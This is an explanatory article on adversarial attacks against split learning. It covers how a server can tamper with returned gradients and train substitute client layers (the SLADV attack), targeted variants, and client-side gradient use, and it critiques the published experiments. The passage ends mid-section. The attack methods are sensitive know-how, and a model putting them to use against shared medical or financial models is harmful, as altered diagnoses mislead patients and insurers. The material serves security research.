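# Adversarial attacks on split learning: how dividing a neural network between clients and a server changes its robustness

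## How a network is split and what an attacker can reach

Split learning trains a single neural network whose layers belong to different parties. The clients, which might be hospitals or phones, keep their raw data and compute the first few layers, and a server computes most of the rest. The two sides exchange only intermediate results and the corrections needed for training. Gupta and Raskar (2018) proposed the method in *Distributed learning of deep neural network over multiple agents* for fields such as medicine and finance, where labelled data are scarce and privacy rules keep institutions from pooling what they have. The method has since spread to language models, and Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning*, review a growing literature in which small organisations adapt models with billions of parameters while holding only a small part of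 them.

Most security research on split learning is about whether the server can reconstruct the clients' private data. An attacker might also make the trained network give wrong answers, such as a false diagnosis that supports an insurance claim. *On the Robustness of Split Learning against Adversarial Attacks* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes itself as the first systematic study of this second danger. Splitting matters here because the strongest known attacks require knowledge of the whole network, which few parties have in split learning.

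### One training step

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer combines its inputs using numbers called weights and passes the result on. Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, which measures how far the predictions are from the right answers. Split learning cuts the chain between the client layers, f₁, and the server layers, f₂, which come after the cut.

The client computes z = f₁(x) from some inputs x. The last layer of f₁ is the cut layer, and its output z is the intermediate activations, which many papers call "smashed data". The client sends z to the server, along with the correct labels y in the simplest arrangement. The server finishes the forward pass, ŷ = f₂(z), and computes the loss L(ŷ, y). It then works backwards through its own layers, calculating a gradient for each weight, which is the rate at which the loss changes as that weight changes, and updates f₂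 accordingly. It also calculates ∂L/∂z, the rate at which the loss changes with each activation, and sends this gradient to the client. *Split learning for health* (Vepakomma, Swedish and colleagues, 2018) specifies that the server sends no other gradient. The client uses the chain rule to continue the backward pass through f₁ and updates its own weights.

Gupta and Raskar showed that this produces the same network as ordinary training, given the same starting weights and order of data. The composition f₂(f₁(x)) is the same function whether one machine computes it or two, and the chain rule gives the same gradients either way. They were concerned with accuracy, but their result also means that the split network has every weakness of the ordinary one, since splitting changes only who holds each part.

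Split learning appeals to clients because it reduces the computation they have to do. Vepakomma and colleagues compared it with federated learning, where every client trains a full copy of the model and a server averages the copies. When 100 clients trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, each client needed about 0.15 teraflops of computation under split learning and 29.4 under federated learning. In a second comparison, which method needed less communication depended on the number of clients. With 100 clients, split learning used 6 GB per client and federated learning used 3 GB, while with 500 clients the figures were 1.2 GB and 2.4 GB.

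### Where the cuts run

Researchers call the arrangement just described vanilla split learning. Its drawback is that the server receives the labels, which in medicine may be diagnoses. U-shaped split learning avoids this by having the client also hold the last few layers, the output layers f₃. The server sends its activations to the client, which completes the prediction, compares it with the label in private and sends a gradient back. The server then sees neither end of the network. Liu and colleagues note that this doubles the traffic, since activations and gradients each cross the link twice. They also explain why hiding the labels matters so much for language models. Such a model learns to predict the next word, so its labels are the input text shifted by one place, and sharing them would reveal the text to the server.

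When there are several clients, their copies of f₁ have to be kept synchronized. In Gupta and Raskar's scheme, the clients train one at a time, each fetching the weights of the client that trained before it. Thapa, Mahawaga Arachchige and colleagues (2022), in *SplitFed*, used split federated learning to let all clients train in parallel with a main server. A second machine, the "fed server", periodically collects their client layers, averages them and sends the average back. Under both schemes, every client comes to hold the client layers that the others use.

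Vertical split learning is for clients that have different data about the same people, whereas the clients described so far have had the same kind of data about different people. *A Taxonomy of Attacks and Defenses in Split Learning* (Shabbir, Kanpak and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a bank and an online shop that want a joint credit score for their shared customers. Each client computes activations from its own features through its own layers, which no other client holds. The server combines the activations, typically by concatenating them, and completes the prediction.

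A network can also be split when it makes predictions, however it was trained. In split inference, also called collaborative inference, the client computes z for a new case and the server computes the rest. Khan and Michalas (2025) point out in *Oops!... They Stole it Again* that neither side computes gradients at this stage, so the client no longer receives ∂L/∂z at every step, as it does during split training. According to *How Breakable Is Privacy* (2025), developers typically set up split inference by training the whole network in the cloud and then moving its early layers onto devices. A cloud operator that does this knows every layer, including those on the devices.

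Fan and colleagues consider the opposite sequence, in which the parties train a split network and the server then hands its layers to the clients, who assemble and use the complete model. Papers about attacks on "split learning" may refer to either situation, and a success rate measured in one is little guide to the other.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a set limit, so that the model gets it wrong. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) defines an input x as adversarial for a classifier f if x lies in the permitted neighbourhood N(x₀, ε) of the original input x₀ and f(x) ≠ f(x₀). The limit ε is called the perturbation budget, and it is meaningful only with a norm, which is a rule for measuring the size of a change. Under the max norm, written ℓ∞, no single coordinate, such as a pixel, may change by more than ε. Under the ℓ2 norm,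 the straight-line distance between x and x₀ may not exceed ε. An attack's success rate is the share of attacked cases in which the model gives a wrong output that the attacker wants, which may be any wrong class or one particular class.

Why should tiny changes work at all? Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that neural networks behave too much like linear functions. Take an output that is a weighted sum of n inputs, with weights of average size m. Moving every input by ε, each in the direction given by the sign of its weight, moves the output by εmn. The budget stays at ε however many inputs there are, while the effect grows with n. From this they derived the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which attacks in one step:

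x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

Here ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, whereas training uses the gradient with respect to the weights. On images of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, an attack with ε = 0.25 raised a simple classifier's error rate to 99.9%.

Real networks are not quite linear, so one large step can miss. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, studied the iterated form, projected gradient descent (PGD):

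xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL))

The attacker takes a small step of size α, and if the result exceeds the budget, the projection Π moves it to the nearest permitted point. The attacker then recomputes the gradient and repeats. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The runs ended at different places but with very similar losses, and they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. PGD is still the standard benchmark for defences, according to *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025).

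Both methods need ∇ₓL, and computing it exactly takes every layer from the input to the loss. An attack that has exact gradients of the target is a white-box attack. (The US standards agency, NIST (2025), uses the term more broadly, for an attacker who knows everything about the system including its training data.)

An attacker without exact gradients has two main options. One is a transfer attack, which involves training a substitute model and computing adversarial examples on it that may also fool the target. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) did this to models hosted by commercial services, using only the labels that the services returned. They queried the target to label a small set of inputs, trained a substitute on them, used the substitute's gradients to choose informative new inputs, and repeated the process with those inputs.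 Models hosted by MetaMind, Amazon and Google misclassified 84.24%, 96.19% and 88.94% of the resulting adversarial examples, respectively.

The other option is a query attack, which uses no substitute model and instead adjusts the input by trial and error based on the target's outputs. The number of queries needed depends on how much the target reveals. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) puts the number at dozens for the strongest attacks when the model returns a score for each class, and thousands when it returns only the predicted label. NIST gives a lower estimate, typically under 1,000 queries for recent methods.

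### A network small enough to work by hand

Let the input have two coordinates, x = (0.4, 0.3), and let each side hold one layer:

z = W₁x, with W₁ = [[1, −1], [2, 0]]

score = w₂ · z, with w₂ = (1, 0.5)

A positive score means class A, and a negative score means class B. The client computes z = (0.4 − 0.3, 2 × 0.4) = (0.1, 0.8) and sends it to the server. The server computes the score 1 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.5, so it predicts class A.

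The gradient of the score with respect to the input is W₁ᵀw₂ = (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.5, −1 × 1 + 0 × 0.5) = (2, −1). The score rises with the first coordinate and falls with the second, so an attacker who wants class B and may move each coordinate by 0.2 lowers the first and raises the second, which gives x′ = (0.2, 0.5). The activations become (−0.3, 0.4) and the score becomes −0.3 + 0.2 = −0.1, so the predicted class flips to B.

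The score fell by 0.2 × (2 + 1) = 0.6, and any budget above 0.5/3, about 0.167, would have been enough. For a linear model like this one, FGSM is exact, meaning no other change within the budget does more damage. Goodfellow and colleagues observed that this also holds for logistic regression, where an ε of 0.25 raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99% on the task of telling 3s from 7s. A change of 0.2 is large for an input of 0.4, but the attack needs a large change only because the model has just two inputs. With 784 inputs, the number of pixels in a 28-by-28 image, and gradient entries of the same average size, a budget of 0.0005 would move the score by 0.59.

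The gradient (2, −1) depends on both W₁, which the client holds, and w₂, which the server holds. If the server knew nothing about W₁ and shifted each coordinate by 0.2 in a random direction, the score would be −0.1, 0.3, 0.7 or 1.1, and only the first of these flips the class. But FGSM uses only the signs of the gradient, so an imitation of W₁ that gave a gradient of, for example, (0.9, −3) would produce the same x′, even though both numbers are badly wrong.

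### Four attackers

The attacker is whoever controls the server or client machine. Shabbir and colleagues distinguish semi-honest parties, who follow the protocol but study the data they handle, from malicious parties, who study the data and also depart from the protocol. The table shows what a malicious party in each position can reach when acting alone.

| Attacker | Layers it knows | Messages it sees | What it can alter | When |
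|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server | Server layers; every layer if it trained the network itself before the split | Clients' activations; labels in the vanilla form; gradients from the output layers in the U-shaped form | Server layers; activations and gradients it passes on; inputs it submits to the finished model | Training, split inference, and after deployment |
| Client | Client layers; output layers too in the U-shaped form | Gradients at the cut layer during training; the server's activations in the U-shaped form; predictions, if the server returns them | Its own inputs, labels and activations; gradients it sends up in the U-shaped form | Training and split inference |
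| Interceptor | None, unless it learns them elsewhere | Activations, and in training also gradients, on a link it can read | The messages on that link | Mainly split inference; training is possible |
| One of several feature holders | Its own client layers only | Gradients for its own activations; the joint prediction, if the server shares it | Its own features and activations, nobody else's | Training and split inference |

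The server in the U-shaped form knows very little about the task. Fan and colleagues assume that it can infer from the structure of its layers that the inputs are images, but not which classes the clients are telling apart. However, it can change the inputs and outputs of its layers without the clients noticing.

The interceptor has the least knowledge but can directly alter what the server receives. *Noise-Aware Misclassification Attack Detection in Collaborative DNN Inference* (2026) considers an adversary who manipulates features on their way from a device to an edge server so that the server's half of the model misclassifies them. A client has a similar opportunity at its own end of the link. *ProtoGuard-SL* (2026) notes that hostile clients in split learning can leave their raw data untouched and tamper with the activations they send. The server has no original activations to compare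 them with.

The kind of harm an attacker can do depends on when they attack. NIST separates evasion, in which the attacker alters an input to a finished model, from poisoning, in which the attacker corrupts the training. A backdoor attack requires both, because the attacker trains the network to respond to a hidden pattern and later puts that pattern into an input.

A server can also obtain the entire network by colluding with clients. Where clients take turns or average their layers, they all hold the same f₁, so the server needs to recruit only one to run PGD with exact gradients. In the vertical form, it would have to recruit every client. A main server would also hold both halves of the network if it averaged unencrypted client weights. Thapa and colleagues assign the averaging to the separate fed server, or to the main server if the weights are encrypted.

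### What hidden layers might protect

Proponents of split learning have often counted model security among its benefits. Thapa and colleagues list it as an advantage over federated learning, and *Split Learning for Distributed Collaborative Training of Deep Learning Models* (2023), a comparison on five health datasets, credits split learning with "enhanced protection over the model". Proponents reason that white-box attacks need all the layers, which no single party has. An operator can also refuse to answer prediction queries, which denies attackers the responses they need to run query attacks or to train substitute models like those Papernot and colleagues built.

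Gupta and Raskar argued mathematically that a server would struggle to recover the client's layers, though they were concerned with data reconstruction. A fully connected layer with N outputs has at least N! equivalent versions, because one can reorder its neurons without changing what the network computes. A server that tried the orderings of a 4,096-neuron layer at one per second would need longer than the age of the universe. The count is correct, but it applies to an attacker who searches for the client's exact weights one ordering at a time. An attacker who wants adversarial examples can train an imitation in the ordinary way, as Fan and colleagues' server does, and the toy network shows how rough the imitation can be. Gupta and Raskar presented their argument as a sketch, without a rigorous analysis.

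Hiding the whole network protects it only partly. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier to resist attack, and it was 46% accurate against their strongest white-box attack and 64% accurate against transfer attacks, so hiding the model raised its accuracy under attack by 18 percentage points. The networks that Papernot and colleagues attacked were also entirely hidden, but they still misclassified most of the adversarial examples. A server or client that attacks a split network starts from a better position than either of these outsiders, because it already holds some of the target's real layers and has to imitate only the rest.

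The benefit of splitting also depends on what it replaces. In federated learning every client has the full model and needs no substitute, so splitting withholds part of the model from a hostile client. This protection is incomplete, because clients can use the gradients they receive to copy the server layers, as *Model Extraction Attacks on Split Federated Learning* (2023) demonstrates. Training in one trusted data centre gives outsiders no part of the model, whereas splitting gives part of it to a server that may be hostile, as Fan and colleagues point out. In their deployment scenario, any client that receives the assembled model after training can compute exact gradients for all of it, while the server still lacks the client layers.

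## How a malicious server attacks layers it cannot see

A server in U-shaped split learning lacks both the client layers f₁ and the output layers f₃, so it cannot compute the exact gradient that FGSM and PGD need. In July 2023 Fan and colleagues published SLADV, an attack for a server in this position. While the real network is training, the server trains an imitation of the client layers. It then joins the imitation to its own layers and computes adversarial examples on the combination, without using any output layers. This makes SLADV an unusual transfer attack, because most of the substitute model consists of layers from the real network. In the main experiment the server held 15 of the network's 18 layers.

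The attacker targets the complete network that the clients deploy after training, for instance to diagnose patients, and wants it to give false or less confident predictions on chosen inputs. The server no longer has any connection to this deployed network, and Fan and colleagues do not describe how an altered image would reach it. SLADV produces a slightly altered copy of an image, so someone with access to the original has to substitute the copy before the network receives it. A patient who submits their own scans could do this in cooperation with the server's operator, but an operator acting alone usually could not. If the server still took part in predictions, as in split inference, it would hardly need adversarial examples, because it could return false activations directly.

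### Training substitute client layers

The server has a few hundred to a few thousand unlabeled images of its own, which need not resemble the clients' images. In the training step below, f̃₁ denotes the substitute client layers and v denotes one of the server's images.

1. A client computes z = f₁(x) and sends it to the server.
2. The server computes u = f₂(z) and returns it, as the protocol requires.
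3. The server also computes f̃₁(v) and the distance L_sim = ‖f̃₁(v) − z‖₂.
4. The client finishes the prediction, compares it with its private label and sends back the gradient ∂L/∂u.
5. The server works out the honest gradient for the client, g₁ = ∂L/∂z, and a second gradient, g₂ = ∂L_sim/∂z. It sends the client the sum g₁ + αg₂.
6. The server updates f₂ with the honest gradient and f̃₁ with the gradient of L_sim, while the client updates f₁ with the sum it received.

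The number α sets how much the server interferes. At α = 0, the server returns unaltered gradients and only studies the activations that pass through it. At higher values, it also pushes the real client layers towards the substitute, so that each becomes more like the other. Fan and colleagues argue that a client cannot detect this from the gradients it receives, but later work on detecting altered gradients has cast some doubt on that claim.

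The attack does not imitate the output layers as well because the server has no labels to train them with, and its images may not belong to the clients' classes. Fan and colleagues also considered matching the outputs of the server layers instead of the activations at the cut. They expected this to work less well because later layers respond to features specific to the task, while early layers respond to features that most images share. They say it usually did work less well, but give no figures.

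### What the matching loss rewards

The distance in step 3 compares activations from two different images, and the procedure does not pair similar images. For example, the client's x might show a frog and the server's v a house number.

Suppose f₁ stays fixed. For a given v, the server's expected loss is the average of ‖f̃₁(v) − f₁(x)‖₂ over the clients' images x. The clients draw x independently of v, so this average depends on v only through f̃₁(v), and the same output vector minimises it for every v. The substitute with the lowest expected loss is therefore a constant function, which outputs a point somewhere in the middle of the clients' activations for every image.

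Suppose the client layers output a single number, which is 0 for dark images, 5 for grey ones and 10 for bright ones, and the client and server each have equal numbers of all three. The output of a perfect copy of f₁ would often be compared with the client's output for a different kind of image, so its average distance would be 4.44. A substitute that always outputs 5 would have an average distance of 3.33, so training would move away from the perfect copy and towards the constant. The constant is useless to the attacker because its output does not change with the image, which leaves no gradient to follow.

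The same problem affects the gradient that the server adds for the client. Differentiating the distance gives g₂ = (z − f̃₁(v))/‖z − f̃₁(v)‖₂, a vector of length 1, and descending along it moves z towards the activations of an unrelated image. Over many steps, this draws the activations of all images towards a common central point. If L_sim were the only loss, both sets of layers could output the same constant and match perfectly. The clients' task prevents this, because a network whose first layers output a constant cannot tell images apart.

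Fan and colleagues offer a theoretical argument that matching does work. Let d be the largest distance between f₁(x) and f̃₁(x) for any input x. Then, they conclude, the gradients of the two functions differ by at most 2d/‖δ‖, where δ is a small change to the input. The reasoning behind such a bound is simple. If two functions never differ by more than d, then over a step δ their changes cannot differ by more than 2d, and dividing by the length of the step turns changes into slopes. (Strictly, this bounds the average slope along the step. A bound on the gradient itself also needs a limit on how sharply the functions curve.)

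But d compares the two functions on the same input, which L_sim never does. In the example above, the perfect copy has d = 0, the ideal case for the bound, and the constant has d = 5, yet L_sim is lower for the constant. Minimising L_sim can therefore make d larger, so the bound may be sound without supporting the training procedure.

The substitute may still be useful in practice. Training lasted only 3,000 steps from random starting weights, which may be too few to reach a constant. The substitute in the experiments consisted of two convolutional layers with skip connections, which pass a layer's input forward unchanged alongside its output. Even rough layers of this kind preserve much of an image's local structure, which the 15 genuine server layers can then process. An attack that uses only the gradient's signs can also tolerate large errors in its magnitude. But the theory does not explain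 why the attack should succeed, so the claim rests on the experiments alone.

### Turning the substitute into adversarial examples

With no output layers in the substitute, the attacker has no class scores to push down. SLADV instead tries to change what the server layers produce. The attacker computes u = f₂(f̃₁(x)) for the original image and u′ = f₂(f̃₁(x + δ)) for the altered one, and looks for a δ within the budget that lowers their cosine similarity:

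cos(u, u′) = (u · u′) / (‖u‖₂ ‖u′‖₂)

This equals 1 when the two vectors point the same way and falls as the angle between them grows. The update rule is δ ← Clip(δ − β · ∂cos/∂δ), where β is the step size and Clip brings the result back inside the budget. Fan and colleagues start from δ = 0 and apply the update K times. In their experiments, β and the budget were both 0.3, and K was 1.

These settings cannot produce an attack. At δ = 0 the two vectors are identical, so their cosine is 1, its maximum. The gradient at a smooth maximum is zero, so a single step leaves the image unchanged. The deployed model's accuracy would not change either, yet the reported drops are around 30 percentage points, so the code must have differed from the description.

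A toy case shows what the difference might have been. Suppose an image gives u = (1, 0), and changing two of its pixels by δ₁ and δ₂ gives u′ = (1, 2δ₁ + δ₂). The cosine between u and u′ is then 1/√(1 + (2δ₁ + δ₂)²), and its gradient at (0, 0) is (0, 0). After a tiny random change of (0.01, 0.01), the gradient is about (−0.06, −0.03). Applying the update as written then gives δ = (0.028, 0.019), and the cosine falls only to 0.997. If the attacker uses the signs of the gradient, as FGSM does, δ reaches the edge of the budget at (0.3, 0.3) in one step, and the cosine falls to 0.74.

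The attack therefore most likely combines a random start with a signed step. This fits the choice of a step as large as the whole budget, and the paper's pseudocode says only to initialise δ, without giving a value. The program might instead have taken signs from a zero start. Since computers rarely calculate an exact zero here, those would be the signs of rounding errors, and the result might be little better than random noise of size 0.3. The code would show which start the attack used. Fan and colleagues promised to release it once the paper was accepted, but a 2025 survey by Shabbir and colleagues lists the attack as having no open implementation.

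Turning u also does not guarantee a wrong answer. If the output layers in the toy case use only the first coordinate to choose between two classes, the attack's change from (1, 0) to (1, 0.9) turns u substantially but leaves the prediction and its confidence unchanged. Fan and colleagues conclude from their analysis that the loss rises as the cosine falls, under what they call mild conditions, and the example shows that such conditions are necessary. In a trained classifier, much of what reaches the last layer is relevant to the class, so a large enough turn will often cross a decision boundary. The attacker still cannot choose which wrong class results, and cannot tell whether the attack has worked without access to the deployed model's predictions.

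### The experiments

Ten clients trained ResNet18, a common image classifier, on 40,000 images from CIFAR-10. The clients held the first two layers and the last one. The server's images came from one of four collections: CIFAR-10 images the clients had not used; CIFAR-100, which has similar photographs in 100 other classes; TinyImageNet, also small photographs; and SVHN, which shows house numbers. Fan and colleagues measured the accuracy drop, which is the model's accuracy on ordinary test images minus its accuracy on altered ones, in percentage points.

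With α = 1 and 4,096 images, accuracy dropped by 27.84 points when the server used SVHN, 29.86 with CIFAR-10, 34.77 with TinyImageNet and 35.22 with CIFAR-100. This left the model, which was right on about 78% of ordinary images, right on between 43% and 51% of the altered ones. The server needed few images, as 128 from CIFAR-100 caused a drop of 20.31 points and 256 caused a drop of 30.31. With CIFAR-10, the drop stayed between 29 and 32 points at every size from 256 to 8,192 images.

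Surprisingly, CIFAR-100 generally served the attacker better than CIFAR-10, the same kind of data the clients used. Fan and colleagues explain that early layers detect low-level features, which all of these photographs share and which house numbers share less. That is plausible, but it is also possible that the substitute learned little about any particular image, as the flaw in the matching loss would lead us to expect, so the choice of images made little difference. The gap between CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 may also be partly chance, because the clients' model has to be retrained from scratch whenever the server's interference changes, and the paper gives no error bars.

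The table shows how the accuracy drop varies with α for each source of images, with 4,096 images throughout. The last column averages the clean accuracy (accuracy on unaltered images) across the four sources.

| α | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | Clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.87 | 12.58 | 15.15 | 14.79 | 80.9 |
| 0.01 | 15.02 | 16.77 | 20.53 | 20.46 | 81.2 |
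| 0.1 | 21.58 | 21.33 | 26.45 | 25.04 | 79.7 |
| 1 | 27.84 | 29.86 | 35.22 | 34.77 | 78.2 |
| 10 | 28.28 | 30.52 | 38.01 | 35.88 | 76.3 |
| 100 | 29.51 | 31.08 | 41.58 | 37.11 | 76.1 |

At α = 0 the server's images cannot influence the clients' model, so the four clean accuracies in that row should differ only by chance. They range from 80.36% to 81.47%, a spread of about one point, so the drop of nearly three points between α = 0 and α = 1 looks real. But a client would find it hard to use this drop to detect the attack, because the client has no honestly trained copy of the model for comparison.

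When the server returns unaltered gradients, SLADV causes a drop of only 11 to 15 points. Most of the reported effect appears once the server tampers with training. In NIST's terms, SLADV is a pure evasion attack at α = 0, and the tampering at higher values of α adds poisoning.

Fan and colleagues attribute the rise to a closer match between the real client layers and the substitute, as their theory predicts. But the table is equally consistent with the extra gradient making the clients' model easier to fool by any method. The gradient pulls the activations of natural images closer together but doesn't limit how the layers respond to artificial noise, so noise of a given size might move an image further relative to its neighbours. Testing the models trained at each value of α with white-box PGD or plain random noise could distinguish the two explanations. If those also did more damage at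 α = 100 than at α = 0, the closer match would explain less of the rise. The paper reports neither test.

### Comparison with ordinary transfer attacks

Fan and colleagues compared SLADV with two transfer attacks designed for unsplit networks, which they call VR and SSA. For VR and SSA, the attacker uses labelled CIFAR-10 images to train a complete substitute with the same architecture as the target. With 1,024 images, VR caused a drop of 19.15 points, SSA 20.88 and SLADV 31.42. With 4,096 images, the drops were 23.71, 25.43 and 29.86 respectively.

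SLADV outperformed the ordinary attacks at every dataset size even though, unlike them, it used no labels. Its lead over SSA shrank from about 10 points to 4 as the dataset grew, because the ordinary attacks kept improving with more data and SLADV did not. A full ResNet18 trained from scratch on a thousand images is a poor classifier, so small datasets put VR and SSA at a particular disadvantage. An attacker with tens of thousands of labelled images might do better to ignore the server layers.

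With honest gradients (α = 0 in the table) and 4,096 CIFAR-10 images, SLADV caused a drop of 12.58 points, about half of what either ordinary attack achieved with the same images and their labels. If the figures are comparable, holding 15 genuine layers helped the attacker less than having labels, and SLADV's lead comes from tampering.

It is unclear whether these results are comparable. Fan and colleagues ran VR and SSA with the hyperparameters suggested in the original papers, but do not state the resulting perturbation budget. If those papers used a budget below 0.3, part of SLADV's advantage comes from altering the images more. It is also unclear whether all three attacks were tested on the same trained model, or whether only SLADV was tested on one that the server had tampered with.

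### How large is a budget of 0.3?

A budget of 0.3 is big for colour photographs, though how big depends on the scale of the pixel values, which Fan and colleagues do not state. If pixels run from 0 to 1, then 0.3 is 76.5/255, more than nine times the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, which Mądry and colleagues used. A mid-grey pixel could move most of the way to black or white. If pixels run from −1 to 1, the budget is about 38/255. If Fan and colleagues standardised the pixels by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, as many programmers do, it is roughly 19/255, still more than twice the usual figure. Mądry and colleagues did allow 0.3 on handwritten digits, but those images are almost entirely black and white, and a change of 0.3 leaves them easy to read. On CIFAR-10, a budget of 0.3 is hard to reconcile with Fan and colleagues' description of adversarial noise as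 imperceptible to humans.

The size of the budget also affects what we can conclude about the substitute from the results. In the linear model from the previous section, a perfectly aimed change of ε to each of n inputs moves the output by εmn. Random changes of +ε or −ε mostly cancel out, so they typically move it by only εm√n. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, so n = 3,072 and √n is about 55. Random noise of size 0.3 therefore moves the output about as far as a perfect attack with a budget of 0.3/55, or 1.4/255 if pixels run from 0 to 1. Even a change that small can alter the prediction for images that the model only just gets right. The attacked model may have had many of these, since it reached about 80% accuracy, whereas a fully trained ResNet18 reaches about 95%.

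Suppose the substitute gives the correct sign for 55% of the inputs, slightly better than chance. The correct changes then outnumber the wrong ones by 10% of n, so the output moves by 0.1εmn. At ε = 0.3, this has the same effect as a perfect attack with a budget of 0.03, or nearly 8/255, which is enough for PGD to defeat an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier on almost every image. Real networks are not linear, and large steps on them have diminishing effects. Still, the calculation shows that a drop of 30 points at this budget could come from a substitute that barely resembles the real layers.

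It also shows why the experiment needed a control with random noise. Without this control, which takes a few minutes to run, we can't tell how much of the 30 points, or of the 11 to 15 points at α = 0, comes from the substitute's gradient. A second useful control would replace the trained substitute with an untrained one of the same shape. The results contain some indirect evidence that the substitute matters. If noise caused the whole drop at α = 0, the drop should not depend on the server's images, but it ranged from 10.87 points with SVHN to 15.15 with CIFAR-100. However, that range comes from only one run per dataset.

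### Deeper clients and other architectures

The clients can make the server's task harder by keeping more layers. Fan and colleagues increased the depth of the client layers from 1 to 4 without changing the server's substitute. On CIFAR-10, the accuracy lost to the attack fell from 29.86 points to 25.74, 21.79 and then 15.89. On CIFAR-100 it fell much less, from 35.22 points to 27.47. The unit of depth is unclear, since the results at depth 1 are identical to those for the main model, which had two client layers. When the server also used a deeper substitute, the attack became only slightly stronger, with an accuracy loss of 18.56 points at depth 4 on CIFAR-10.

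This is the best evidence in the paper that the quality of the imitation matters, because a deeper substitute did better than a shallow one against client layers of the same depth. It also qualifies the claim that the server needs no knowledge of the clients' architecture. In the main experiment the server imitated two client layers with two convolutional layers, which Fan and colleagues justify by assuming that the server has some general knowledge of the field. A server that guessed wrongly would be closer to the case at depth 4, where two layers imitated a longer stack. A cut that hinders the server may also help other attackers.

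The choice of network made a similar difference. Averaged over the four image sources, accuracy dropped by 27.37 points for EfficientNet, 31.92 for ResNet18, 38.45 for DenseNet and 39.04 for MobileNet. Fan and colleagues suggest that MobileNet is too simple to learn enough distinguishing features, and that DenseNet's many skip connections carry errors from early layers to the end. They add that the same two networks were also more vulnerable under VR and SSA, which suggests that the ranking reflects each network's general fragility more than anything specific to splitting. The paper gives no clean accuracies for the other three architectures, so we can't calculate what share of their correct predictions the attack overturned.

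### Better ways to imitate the client layers

Attacks that reconstruct clients' private data also need substitute client layers, and several train them without comparing random pairs of images. *A Stealthy Wrongdoer* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) proposes FORA, an attack by a server that follows the protocol and only observes. As Shabbir and colleagues describe it, the server trains its substitute to produce activations that, as a collection, are hard to distinguish from the clients' activations. One part of the loss comes from a discriminator, a small network that learns to tell real activations from imitated ones, and another measures the statistical distance between the two collections. A substitute that gave the same output for every input would fail both tests, because the clients' outputs vary.

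Matching the collections of outputs does not guarantee a good gradient either. If inputs are distributed symmetrically around zero, f(x) = x and f̃(x) = −x produce identical collections of outputs but have opposite slopes, so an attacker who relied on f̃ would push every input the wrong way. In real networks, the structure of convolutional layers and of natural images rules out many such cases, but probably not all.

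Labels constrain the server's imitation of the client layers more tightly. In *Passive Inference Attacks on Split Learning via Adversarial Regularization* (2023), the server in U-shaped split learning uses its own labelled data to train imitations of both the client layers and the output layers, with the real server layers frozen between them. Because each image has a correct label, the imitated client layers have to pass on some information about its content. The paper also reports that the last few layers of a network are so flexible that they can learn to fit the server's dataset while neither imitation behaves like the original. The server therefore flips some of the training labels at random, which makes memorising them less useful.

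That difficulty gives some support to Fan and colleagues' decision to leave out the output layers. A server that overcame it would have a complete substitute with class scores, and could run PGD towards a class of its choosing. However, these papers are about recovering data or labels, and they do not measure whether adversarial examples made with their substitutes work on the clients' model.

*Exploiting Edge Features for Transferable Adversarial Attacks in Distributed Machine Learning* (2025) studied networks divided among devices for purposes other than split learning. It found that adversarial examples transfer far better when the attacker trains a substitute on intermediate features leaked from the target. This supports SLADV's premise that activations at a cut help an attacker imitate the layers beyond it. However, the paper does not test SLADV's matching loss, and its attacker does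 not tamper with training.

### Choosing the wrong answer

An arbitrary wrong answer is of limited use for the insurance fraud that Fan and colleagues have in mind, because the fraudster needs a particular diagnosis. AdvUSL, which He, Hu and colleagues presented at a 2024 conference, aims to produce a chosen output. According to Khan and Michalas, the attacker trains a lightweight substitute model on limited labelled data and learns how intermediate activations correspond to labels. Shabbir and colleagues add that AdvUSL changes the input step by step under an ℓ∞ budget, and assumes the attacker knows the architecture of the client layers and has data resembling the clients'.

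SLADV pushes an image's representation away from its starting point in whatever direction is easiest. A targeted attacker instead alters the image to move its representation towards a chosen target, such as the activations typical of a scan that shows a tumour. The attacker therefore needs labelled examples of the class it wants to imitate. U-shaped split learning hides the clients' labels, but it cannot stop a server that has guessed what the network is for from obtaining labelled scans elsewhere.

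AdvUSL thus requires more than SLADV does, but its result would be more useful. It is unclear how often the attack succeeds, since neither survey reports a success rate and Shabbir and colleagues list no open code for it. The surveys differ on the stage at which it operates. Khan and Michalas describe it as an attack on the training process and classify it as poisoning, whereas Shabbir and colleagues describe an ordinary adversarial example.

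Surveys have also misdescribed SLADV. Khan and Michalas class it as poisoning in one place and as a server-side backdoor in another, although it plants no trigger in the network. Shabbir and colleagues correctly class it as an adversarial attack, but their general formula adds the perturbation to the activations, while SLADV adds it to the image. They also list a single client in their summary, though the experiments had ten. Neither survey reran the attack, and no independent replication appears to exist, so the figures from July 2023 are still the only detailed measurements of it.

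## How a malicious client uses the gradients it receives

A malicious client holds the real client layers but lacks the server layers, the reverse of a malicious server's position. At every training step, the server returns the gradient ∂L/∂z, which an honest client uses to update its weights. A malicious client can also use this gradient to work out how to alter an image, or to train a copy of the server layers.

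### An exact gradient for one step

By the chain rule, the input gradient that FGSM and PGD need is the product of two factors, one from each side of the cut:

∇ₓL = J₁(x)ᵀ · ∂L/∂z

Here J₁(x) is the Jacobian of the client layers, a table of how fast each activation changes with each input value, and ᵀ means its rows and columns are swapped. The client can compute J₁ because it holds f₁, and the server supplies the other factor. This takes almost no extra work because the client already runs a backward pass through f₁ to update its weights and only has to continue it to the pixels.

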